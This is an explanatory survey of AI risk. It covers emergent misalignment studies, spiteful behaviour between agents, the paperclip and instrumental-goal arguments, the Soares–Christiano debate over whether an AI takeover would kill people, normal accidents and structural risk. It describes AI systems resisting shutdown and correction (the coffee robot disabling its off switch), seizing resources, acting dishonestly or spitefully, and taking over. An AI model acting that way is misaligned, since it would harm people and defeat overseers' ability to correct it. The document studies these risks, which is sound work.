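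These results are strong evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches a model entirely to an evil character, because such a character should answer questions far from the fine-tuning data as wickedly as questions close to it. The results are compatible with fine-tuning strengthening a villainous tendency more for some prompts than for others. Nadaf's interventions suggest that such a tendency exists. It is less clear how widely the same tendency explains the effect, because the already misaligned models in which Nadaf found closely matching directions had all been fine-tuned on advice. Li and colleagues also find close agreement among models fine-tuned on advice, but little or none between those models and models fine-tuned on code.

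Other explanations don't require a hostile character. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. They had models answer a morality questionnaire in the roles of 100 different people. The original GPT-4o gave the most extreme possible rating in 19% of its answers, compared with 73% for the version fine-tuned on insecure code. Fine-tuning on secure code also raised the figure, to 48%, so part of the damage comes from fine-tuning of any kind.

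In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) produced misalignment by fine-tuning a model on data that was merely false, namely wrong answers to mathematics problems. As the answers became more wrong, the model's rate of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. The model still favoured the true answers in multiple-choice tests, so it had learned to say things it did not believe. When the researchers instead presented a false fact as part of a coherent story, the model believed it more deeply and, for 11 of 12 facts, became less misaligned. They attribute the misalignment to the inconsistency between what the model says and what it believes. One could also say the model had learned to be dishonest, and the characteristics that changed most inside it were dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism.

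The cause is still unresolved, partly because of how misalignment is measured. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on eight kinds of bad behaviour, from deception to hostility towards humans, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. A model that flatters users and makes things up can get the same score as one that expresses a wish for people to die, although only the second gives any evidence of hostility.

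### Spite and threats between agents

Hostility can also arise because it is advantageous. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. This includes vengefulness, which is common in people, and a general wish to harm others, which is rare.

Levine's model of the ultimatum game shows how spite can be profitable. A second player who puts weight *a* on the other's money accepts a demand for x of the $10 only if (10 − x) + *a*x is at least zero, which means

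x ≤ 10/(1 − *a*).

A selfish player accepts any demand, but a spiteful player with *a* at −0.5 rejects any demand above $6.67. A first player who knows this has to leave the spiteful player at least $3.33, so the spiteful player ends up with more money than the selfish one.

Threats work the same way. Carrying out a failed threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, so others may not believe a purely selfish agent. A spiteful agent would enjoy the other side's loss, which makes its threats credible. Training that rewards success in bargaining might therefore favour spiteful agents, even though no one intended it. But spite helps only if the other side can recognise it, and Macé and colleagues doubt that it often could. If neither side gives way, both lose, though a spiteful agent minds this less because the other side loses too.

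Competition can favour spite even when nobody notices it. Suppose developers train many programs together and keep only the one with the highest score. An action that lowers a program's score by one point and its closest rival's by three improves the program's chance of being kept. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* warns of the same problem in tournaments that give prizes by rank. Macé and colleagues recommend selecting programs by their absolute scores instead.

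Machines might also learn vengeance from people, who often retaliate even when it does them no good. Or they might learn punishments that training never tests. If two agents cooperate because each would punish a betrayal forever, neither betrays the other, so the punishment never happens and training gives no signal that it is far too harsh.

Current language models sometimes act as if they were spiteful. *neuralFOMO* (2025), whose experiments have models choose how to divide points with an opponent, reports that Qwen-3-30B gave up four points of its own to reduce its opponent's score. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), small models played a game in which each player can contribute to a common pool and then pay to punish others. People contribute more when punishment is possible, but the models contributed slightly less, and several of them punished the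 players who had contributed most. This looks like malice towards the generous. The models picked out the most conspicuous contributor from the start, whatever had happened before, and how much punishment a model received in one round had almost no bearing on how much it dealt out in the next, so they were not taking revenge.

### Malevolence or imitation

ChaosGPT's instructions left it no harmless way to succeed, so if someone blocked its first attempt, a capable version would probably look for another way to do harm, as the malevolent waterworks system would. Its underlying aim might still be to obey. If it stopped when its owner withdrew the instructions, the harm was a means of obeying, but if it carried on, the harm had become an end in itself.

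Qwen-3-30B hurt its opponent when a harmless option would have earned it four more points, as a malevolent player would. But it may have been trying to finish ahead of the opponent, in which case the harm was a means of winning. A better test would let it reduce the score of a player who could not affect its rank.

For emergent misalignment the evidence is weaker still, because most of the experiments score single answers to single questions. They offer no second route to harm that researchers could block, and they give the model no other aim that it could reach harmlessly. They do show that the models behave inconsistently. Every model that Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned looked more harmful when they scored the worst of ten answers than when they scored only one. An agent with a steady wish to hurt people would do so more regularly, unless it was hiding that wish. On present evidence,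 these models imitate malice in some contexts but do not pursue harm. Researchers could test this by giving a misaligned model a practical task with several ways to cause harm, blocking them one by one, and seeing whether it looks for another.

A good enough imitation could pass that test. A model that consistently played a villain would look for another route when someone blocked the first, because the villain would. For the purpose of predicting its behavior, the model would be malevolent, whether or not it felt any hatred.

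Whether a model intends harm affects which remedies will protect its future users, though it makes no difference to someone who has already electrocuted himself by following its advice. Wang and colleagues restored one misaligned model with only 200 harmless training examples. A model that has merely picked up a habit from bad data won't resist such retraining, but one committed to doing harm might try to avoid it or pretend that it had worked. Even without resistance, retraining may be less reliable than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly fast recovery that depended largely on the length of the training answers. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could push their models into misalignment and back repeatedly.

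## The view that indifference is enough

A machine could destroy humanity without wishing anyone harm, if people were in the way of its goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gave this view its best-known wording in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI would neither hate nor love people, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

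The usual illustration is Bostrom's machine that cares only about making paperclips. It would not stop at steel wire, because fields, cities and human bodies all contain matter that it could turn into paperclips or into machines for making them. It gives people no weight, like the waterworks system with w at zero. The argument runs as follows:

1. A highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, including one in which people do not count.
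2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and harder to reach if someone switches the machine off.
3. People use resources that the machine could use, and they can switch it off.
4. So a sufficiently capable machine with such a goal would take what people need to live, or remove them as a threat.

These steps don't explain why anyone would build a machine with such a goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that this could happen because people cannot write down everything they care about, and a machine gives no weight to what they leave out.

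### Intelligence without wisdom

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the first step the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could use this skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a machine with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

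Many people object that a truly intelligent machine would realise that killing everyone is wrong. Bostrom answers with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Perhaps that is irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner. Similarly, even if a fully rational being would have to be moral, a machine could lack that part of rationality and still plan better than any human.

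This shows only that such a machine is possible. Bostrom also thought it likely, since a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to program than human values. That argument looked more convincing in 2012 than it does now, because developers of language models don't write down a goal in one line, and a model learns a great deal about what people value from its training text. It may still not come to share those values.

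### What helps with almost any goal

In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro told a conference that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) predicted that, unless designed very carefully, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources, much like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) had called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

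Bostrom prefers to call them instrumental goals, because "drive" suggests an inner urge. Most people file a tax return to stay out of trouble, not because they have a drive to file one. Both writers also list exceptions.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps the chess robot | When it would not help |
|---|---|---|
| Staying switched on | A robot that is off plays no chess | The goal is to be off |
| Keeping the same goal | A robot that someone reprograms to play draughts will play less chess | Others will cooperate only with an agent that has visibly changed its goals |
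| Thinking better | Better algorithms find better moves | Reliable advice is available more cheaply |
| Getting more resources | More computers allow deeper calculation | Taking them costs more than they bring, or rivals already hold them |

The second exception is that a machine might deliberately give itself a taste for retribution to make its threats credible, a point Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. A machine that began with no feelings about anyone could thus make itself vengeful to serve its original goal.

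A modest goal does not solve the problem by itself. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make only 32 paperclips. Suppose it has made them and is 99.9% sure that it counted correctly. If another check would make it 99.99% sure, a machine that maximises its expected success will make that check, and then the next one. It will keep acquiring resources for further checks as long as this sacrifices nothing it cares about. Its designers could give it one point for success and subtract 0.001 points for each check. It would then stop at once, because the first check would gain it only 0.0009 points, less than the penalty. But they would have to foresee every such loophole. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, warns that simple fixes tend to produce the same behaviour in a more complicated form.

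The prediction is much stronger for a machine with no serious rivals than for an ordinary one. Bostrom says that an agent without easy ways to gather resources may not find it worthwhile to gather more, and that equally powerful agents complicate matters in ways no one fully understands. A weaker machine might do best by cooperating with people. He warns that its cooperation would not guarantee their safety, because a machine that calculates the digits of pi would turn against people as soon as it expected to get more digits that way.

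These arguments began as informal reasoning about what would be useful to an ideal planner. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call them intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical" and put them into a formal model. Such a model can show that resources are useful for most goals, but not that a particular machine plans well enough, or far enough ahead, to act on that.

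### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, pointed out that when a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be terrible. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot about food. Wiener gave much the same warning in 1960.

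Drafting a machine's objective more carefully may not be enough. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the objective to a contract, which almost never covers every situation because writing a complete one would be impossible or too expensive. The paper therefore advises designers to plan for a permanent gap between what they specify and what they want. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that even a correct objective can leave a problem if the machine knows things its owners do not.

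Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out mathematically when leaving something out of an objective is harmful. In their model, people care about L features of the world and would always like more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. A robot is given an objective that includes only J of these features, with J less than L. Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state as the robot changes it, every feature missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level.

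The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot has finished maximizing its score but has left some unmentioned feature above its minimum. It could reduce that feature slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature in its objective. This would raise its score, so it had not finished.

Suppose a system divides 12 units of a resource among three goods, say food, housing and clean air, and each good is worth the natural logarithm of the amount spent on it. Each further unit is then worth less than the one before, and having none of a good is infinitely bad. The best split is 4, 4, 4. If the designers include only food and housing in the system's objective, it will move towards 6, 6, 0.

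| Food, housing, clean air | The system's score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.9, 5.9, 0.2 | 3.55 | 1.94 |
| 5.99, 5.99, 0.02 | 3.58 | −0.33 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 3.58 | minus infinity |

Early on, the system takes two units of clean air and people lose only a quarter of a point. The worst damage comes at the end, when the system takes the last 0.2 units to raise its score by 0.03. It has no hostility toward clean air, and would take those 0.2 units for an even smaller gain.

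Omitting something people value from an objective is not always harmful. If each unit of each good were always worth one point, 6, 6, 0 would be worth 12 points, the same as 4, 4, 4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition for disaster. Roughly, if any change to the world becomes impossible or bad when taken far enough, and an omitted feature can fall low enough, then optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level. Food, air and freedom probably meet this condition, because people cannot make up for having none of one by having more of another.

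The harm also does not always show at first. If the split starts at 1, 1, 10, optimising the same flawed objective initially moves it towards 4, 4, 4, which improves people's lives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find this pattern in a simplified model of a service that recommends videos or posts. Its designers can easily measure advertising revenue but can hardly measure the well-being of the community. When the service optimises two of the four things that people value, the total value rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two the designers choose. The success of an early version is therefore poor evidence that a more powerful one will also succeed.

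The theorems assume that the system optimises as far as it can. A system that stopped at 5, 5, 2 would do little harm, and many real programs stop early because they are not capable enough to continue. The omitted good must also compete for the same resources. For example, a machine whose objective leaves out poetry has no reason to destroy printed poems unless it needs the paper. Both protections weaken as machines improve, because a more capable machine can optimise further and can use more kinds of resources.

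### Two remedies and the off switch

One remedy is to forbid the robot to change anything its objective does not mention. In the example, clean air stays at 4, the robot has eight units left for the other two goods, and it chooses 4 and 4. But under this rule it can't improve a bad starting point. If the goods started at 1, 1 and 10, with clean air at 10, it would have only two units to divide and would leave everything as it was. It is also hard to forbid changes to many things that no one has listed.

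The other remedy is to let people correct the objective as they go. Someone who noticed the air getting worse at 5, 5, 2 could add clean air to the objective, and the system would return to 4, 4, 4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular corrections can guarantee improvement, up to a point, if the system does not waste resources and does not change the world faster than people can react. The system must also not prevent the corrections, but by the argument about instrumental goals, a capable machine has a reason to prevent them.

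Russell, in *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates this with a robot whose objective is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it disables its off switch and then uses a Taser on the other customers in the queue. Russell proposes to build robots that aim to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are. Such a robot would reason that it should let a person switch it off, because the person will do so only if it is doing something wrong, which it wants to avoid.

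Slides on the website of the Future of Life Institute (2019), a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from technology, set this out as a choice between acting at once, switching itself off, and waiting for a person to decide. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 points to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth zero. If it waits, the person will approve a good plan and stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 6 points on average. A robot that was certain its plan was worth 10 points would gain nothing by waiting. If people sometimes stopped good plans by mistake, that robot would lose by waiting and so have a reason to disable the switch.

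Russell's robot leaves its off switch alone because it gives great weight to what people want and expects them to know more about this than it does. It is therefore not an example of a safe but indifferent machine. The proposal gives developers a goal, but they still have to build a machine that cares about what people want and keep it uncertain about what that is. A robot that had learned enough about people to trust its own judgement over theirs would stop deferring to them.

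### Whether a little care would be enough

A powerful machine might not need to care about people very much. Suppose the system in the example has R units to divide and gives clean air a small weight w, while food and housing each have a weight of one. It maximises

ln(food) + ln(housing) + w ln(air),

and the best split gives clean air Rw/(2 + w) units. If people need m units of clean air to survive, they get them once

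w ≥ 2m/(R − m).

With 12 units in all and a need of one, w has to be at least 2/11, or about 0.18. With 12 million units, a w of one in six million is enough, because a system that rich gets so little from one more unit of food or housing that even very faint care for air outweighs it. In the waterworks example, by contrast, any weight below 0.2 failed to protect the town, because the system had only one choice to make and was not rich enough for the cost of river water to be trivial.

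This reassuring result depends on the system getting less and less from each additional unit of its own goods. A paperclip maximiser values its billionth paperclip as much as its first. If it adds a concern for people of w ln(air) to its count of paperclips, and each unit of resources makes one paperclip, it devotes exactly w units to air, however large R becomes. People then survive only if w is at least m. If it also values air linearly, at less than one paperclip per unit, it devotes nothing to air. A tiny weight on people may therefore fail to protect them from a system whose returns don't diminish.

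Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, debated this view in 2023. Soares had written *But why would the AI kill us?* to explain why a superintelligence that gave people no weight would not just leave them alone and mine asteroids. He argues that it could mine asteroids and still kill people. It would use living things as fuel if they held more energy than it took to extract. If it ignored the Earth and enclosed the sun to capture its light, the Earth would freeze. People might also build a second superintelligence, which would be a dangerous rival, so it would be prudent for the first to kill them before they did.

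Soares doesn't expect trade to save people either, because a sufficiently capable machine could turn their atoms into a better trading partner. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and the rest are still around because some people like them.

Christiano replied in the comments that an AI takeover might well kill billions of people, but that the chance was closer to 50% than 99%. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by about a month. With so little at stake, even a very slight preference for or against human survival would decide whether it killed everyone. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and human societies spend more than that on things like preserving nature and respecting gods that hardly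 anyone believes in. Christiano knew of no good reason to be confident that an AI would care even less than that about people.

He thought three other causes of mass death more likely than pure indifference. AIs at war with each other might seize resources from people because a lead of a few days could decide the war. A weak AI might kill people, or threaten to, while still trying to take control. Or an AI might have a particular preference that is bad for people, such as wanting to turn the Earth into a data centre. The first two fit the formula well, because the outcome of a struggle depends on how much the AI has now, not how much it could have in a million years. R is then small, so an AI's slight care for people no longer protects them.

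Soares answered that he had argued only about an AI that did not care at all. He agreed that an AI might well care a little about something like human beings, but he expected such an AI to replace humanity with an improved imitation, which he counted as killing people. He also thought one AI would probably win quickly, without a long fight over resources. Another participant disputed his point about rivals, arguing that an advanced AI society could give every human several superintelligent guards for a trivial share of its resources.

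In a later exchange, Christiano argued from the example of humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, who do care slightly about much weaker creatures. Soares replied that a being can care about the wishes of a weaker one in many ways, most of which people would not enjoy. An AI might, for example, grant foolish wishes that ruined those who made them. But the discussion made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI might keep people and reshape them to its taste instead of killing them.

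The two sides agree on more than they seem to. If w is exactly zero and the AI is powerful enough, Soares's conclusion is hard to avoid. Christiano mainly denies that anyone can be confident that w is zero. No one has measured w, so the probabilities in this debate are personal guesses, which can change. One contributor lowered the estimated chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people from 50% to about 20%. None of the contributors regarded a takeover that left people alive as acceptable.

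Yudkowsky and Soares took the stronger position in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares whether superhuman AI would kill us all, he said yes, if people build it soon with "anything remotely like modern methods". The title combines a claim that people would lose control with a claim that no one would survive, and Christiano's argument counts against only the second. Critics in the 2023 discussion had already objected to this kind of certainty, and one compared it to climate activists falsely saying that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone. The comparison is fair, since a person could accept nearly all the reasoning about loss of control and still think that an AI that cared slightly about people, or had some use for them, would keep many of them alive.

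### Caplan's answer

In 2016 Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of four statements he denied. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, and that a paperclip maximiser would harm people without hating them and would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. He disagreed that AI might plausibly gain in ability very fast, or end up far ahead of people. He also denied that these claims together amounted to a serious problem, since no creature is automatically nice, including human beings. He said Yudkowsky's conclusion would require showing that AIs have a substantial chance of being dangerously un-nice. Caplan found this plausible, but only because governments would build such machines on purpose, which he found no more frightening than the un-nice governments that already exist.

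Caplan was right that "not automatically nice" is a weak premise. It restates the orthogonality thesis, which is about what is possible, not how likely it is. But one of his readers pointed out that he had also accepted the paperclip argument. If a harmless-sounding goal is enough to make a machine dangerous, people can build a dangerous machine by accident, and no wicked government is needed. Yudkowsky made the same point by asking whether Caplan thought a paperclip maximiser would be harmless even if it was smarter than people, doubted that it would become much smarter, or doubted that anyone would build one unintentionally.

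Caplan's position is most consistent if he meant that machines would not become much smarter than people. An indifferent machine of roughly human ability would face police, competitors and owners who could unplug it, so cooperating would usually serve it better than attacking. Similar constraints let people live among many indifferent people and firms. But his evidence for slow progress is weaker now. He wrote that he would be grateful for self-driving cars within ten years, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities. Steady progress does not prove that machines will suddenly leap far beyond human ability, but a machine could also become dangerous by gradually getting far enough ahead.

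Another of Caplan's readers quoted the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who expects very intelligent AIs to be interested mostly in each other, just as people are interested in other people and not in ants. People have not exterminated ants, and their indifference has been safe for most ants because people can do so little with what ants have. But people still destroy ants' nests when they build roads, although they have no use for the nests' atoms and do not fear that ants will build a rival civilisation.

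### Language models and single goals

The paperclip maximiser has a single, precisely defined goal that never changes. A language model seems quite different, since it can write a sonnet, correct a tax form and argue both sides of a debate within an hour, with no obvious purpose common to all three. If such a model has no lasting goal, it has no reason to gather resources or prevent people from switching it off.

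Omohundro would say the design makes no difference. His argument applies to any system that tries to accomplish something, whether it consists of neural networks or logical rules, and he extends it to companies and insect hives. He also expects muddled systems to become more consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting time and money. Competitors can exploit such a person, and a machine able to improve itself would have reason to remove the same flaw before anyone exploited it. As it removed more such flaws, its behaviour would approach that of a perfect maximiser.

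Bostrom doubts that the pressure to be consistent is so strong. An agent that expects no one to exploit its inconsistencies, or that refuses to bet, loses little by keeping them and avoids the effort of removing them. Becoming more rational is worthwhile only if the benefit exceeds the effort. He compares this with the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain. Christiano similarly expects most minds to have messy preferences. He considers this a source of hope because such preferences are more likely to include a little concern for people.

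Developers can supply the pressure themselves. Customers want agents that finish long tasks without help, so training rewards models for overcoming obstacles. A model with no purpose of its own may still pursue one for the length of a task, and a task such as keeping a service running includes staying switched on. This is a weaker version of the paperclip argument, in which the danger depends on how long the task lasts, how capable the agent is, and how consistently it sticks to its goal. An agent has little time to take over anything during an hour-long task, but a task that runs for years, with access to money and computers, is much closer to the case Omohundro described.

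Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result assumes even less. They treat the robot as a black box, so the result applies to any process that keeps raising an incomplete score. For example, a company might test two versions of its website every week and always keep the one that gets more clicks. The software does not have to plan ahead or want anything, and no employee has to want users to be miserable, but if misery brings clicks, the website will gradually make users more miserable.

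## The view that no agent is needed

Some writers argue that machines could cause a catastrophe even if none of them pursued a goal. They draw on studies of industrial accidents, in which sociologists and engineers have found that small faults can combine into disasters nobody foresaw. They also draw on work by political scientists and AI researchers that describes how competition can push people, companies and states towards an outcome none of them wants.

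### Normal accidents

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The sociologist Charles Perrow concluded from the accident that some technologies will have disasters no matter how carefully people run them. In *Normal Accidents* (Perrow 1999), first published in 1984, he attributes this to their complexity and tight coupling.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines a system as interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. A system is tightly coupled if each part depends closely on many others, so that a change in one quickly changes the rest. Operators can often cope with one of these properties, because they have time to work out what is going wrong in a complex system with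 some slack, and they know what to expect from a simple system that is tightly coupled. When a system has both properties, a small fault can spread before anyone understands it.

A stuck sensor that shuts one valve at the waterworks is a simple fault. But suppose the closed valve raises the pressure in another pipe, the pipe bursts, and the water floods the cabinet that houses the alarm, so nobody calls the engineer. None of these parts has a goal, and an inspector who tested the pipe and the alarm separately might have found nothing wrong with either.

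The usual remedy is a backup or another alarm. Perrow objects that every new device is also a new part that can interact with all the others. A system of 10 parts has 45 pairs that might interact, and an eleventh part adds 10 more, even if its only purpose is safety. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow's book, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown at Chernobyl.

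### The false alarm of June 1980

A safeguard also caused one of the best-known false alarms of the Cold War. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks by satellite and radar, sent warnings to other command posts, including Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. A broken line could have kept a real warning from getting through, so NORAD's equipment sent test messages down the lines day and night. Each test message had the form of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go.

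Early on 3 June 1980, a computer chip failed and began replacing some zeros with 2s. Screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, then more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started their engines. Duty officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. The screens cleared, then showed land-based missiles on their way, and soon the Pentagon's screens showed an attack too. Senior officers conferred by telephone, checked the satellites and radars directly, and decided that the missiles did not exist. By then an airborne command post in the Pacific had taken off.

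The same thing happened three days later, and engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent chip. They replaced it and rewrote the test message so that it no longer mentioned missiles.

Both of Perrow's properties were present. Nobody had foreseen that a broken chip could turn a message that the line was working into a report of 220 missiles, and the alarm reached the bomber crews within minutes. The system had some slack, because the officers could check sensors whose data did not pass through the chip and were not required to act on the screens alone. A machine that launched missiles whenever the screens showed an attack would have started a nuclear war that morning, even though, like the stuck sensor at the waterworks, it had no goal.

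### Organisations that rarely fail

A rival group of researchers thinks Perrow is too gloomy. They studied organisations that do dangerous work with few disasters, such as air traffic control and the crews of two American aircraft carriers, and called them high-reliability organisations. They credited the good record to leaders who gave safety the same priority as performance, staff at every level who could act on a problem, careful study of near misses and, in direct contradiction to Perrow, plenty of backups.

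Dulac and colleagues reply that these organisations were never tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, so a controller has time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing in bad weather. In combat, with less freedom to wait, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The examples therefore fit Perrow's theory quite well, since the systems with slack are safe.

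But Dulac and colleagues also reject Perrow's conclusion that accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable. Perrow considered only one way to make such systems safer, adding backups. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling, and a ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody has predicted every way it might sink. The new test message at NORAD was this kind of repair, because it removed the hazard without adding a device. Perrow's own advice is fairly similar. According to Collins, in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, he wanted people to limit the damage a failure can do, and to ban nuclear weapons and nuclear power because their failures could be too large.

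High-reliability methods would be hard to copy in AI. The researchers who described them wrote that staff in these organisations know almost everything technical about what they are doing, and nobody knows a large language model that well. The Space Shuttle is a closer comparison. It had just over 4,000 components in the most critical categories and flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems. Two of the five shuttles that flew in space were lost with their crews.

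### Structural risk

The alarm of 1980 was dangerous because two governments had weapons ready to destroy each other within the hour, and each feared a surprise attack. A better chip would have prevented the alarm, but it would not have changed those conditions.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, call this kind of danger structural. Analysts at the time mostly divided the risks of AI into misuse, where someone uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm and on one person who could have acted differently, such as a criminal or a careless engineer. In a structural case, changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow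 moving.

Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables meant a government had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent view, this helped turn a crisis into a world war that most participants entered for defensive reasons. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but if that view is right, they helped cause the war while working as designed.

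AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. Missile submarines deter an attack because an enemy cannot find them all and so cannot escape retaliation. If AI made them easy to track, each side might fear losing its submarines and feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. A war could then begin without any AI system malfunctioning or giving an order.

No government can remove this pressure alone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the American defence official Bob Work, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from their speed. If an adversary held the same policy in good faith, a false report about either side would be enough to start an arms race. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore recommend shared rules and institutions. They point out that rival states have created these before, as in the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

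It is hard to say which harms belong in this category, because incentives play some part in nearly every accident and crime. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that a class of risks in which structural causes are "especially important" would have vague boundaries. The word "structural" can also sound like an excuse. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah says that it suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition does not imply this, since a company that cuts corners under competitive pressure may still be negligent.

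### Getting what can be measured

Since 2019 several researchers have described slow disasters that would need neither malice nor malfunction. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the fact that some goals are much easier to measure than others. A campaign can find out by trial and error which messages make Bob vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps the ones that score well, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal.

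Suppose a mayor judges a police force by how many crimes people report and how safe they say they feel. At first, better software helps the police prevent crime, and both figures improve. Once the police have used up the easy ways of preventing crime, they can improve the figures faster by discouraging complaints and hiding their failures. The mayor wants safe streets and never intends this, but she has no better measure to rely on. Christiano expects the same to happen with companies that pursue profit and with laws whose drafters want them to look effective.

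People can stop this process as long as they notice that a measure has gone wrong and can replace it. Christiano thinks that choosing better measures will eventually become too complicated for people, who will hand the job to systems that also learned by pursuing measurable results. A state that slows down may fall behind its rivals. Many people will be getting richer, so there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Christiano calls this outcome "going out with a whimper". The owner of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot could correct its one incomplete objective, but Christiano's scenario involves millions of objectives, and correcting one does little about the rest.

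### Production without people

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) focuses on competition. In his main story, companies buy software that does the work of managers. The companies that rely on it most make deals faster, and the others have to follow or fall behind. Automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other, until together they can produce everything they need without human workers. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so regulators who judge companies by the welfare of consumers find nothing to prosecute. Eventually production uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

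Critch then retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks that automate themselves instead of falling behind. Both versions end the same way as the first. He calls such a process robust because it continues when someone interferes with one participant, and agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who performs which step. A group of friends walking to a restaurant has both properties. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says roles such as producer and consumer explain the outcome better than the particular companies that fill them.

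A simple calculation shows why it may achieve little to reform companies one at a time. Suppose that companies where people approve every important decision produce 90% of all goods and grow by 5% a year. The rest have dropped human approval and grow by 15%. After t years, the ratio of supervised to unsupervised production is

9 × (1.05/1.15)^t.

| Year | Supervised share if nobody acts | If half of the unsupervised production returns to human approval at the start | If a rule removes the difference in growth |
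|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| 10 | 78% | 88% | 90% |
| 24 | 50% | 68% | 90% |
| 50 | 9% | 17% | 90% |

If nobody acts, human approval almost disappears within 50 years, although no company has changed its policy and no one wanted this result. Persuading half of the unsupervised companies to require human approval delays the halfway point by only eight years. A rule that removed these companies' advantage would stop the decline. The calculation assumes that the advantage lasts, but it might not, because unsupervised companies could make expensive mistakes or customers could avoid them.

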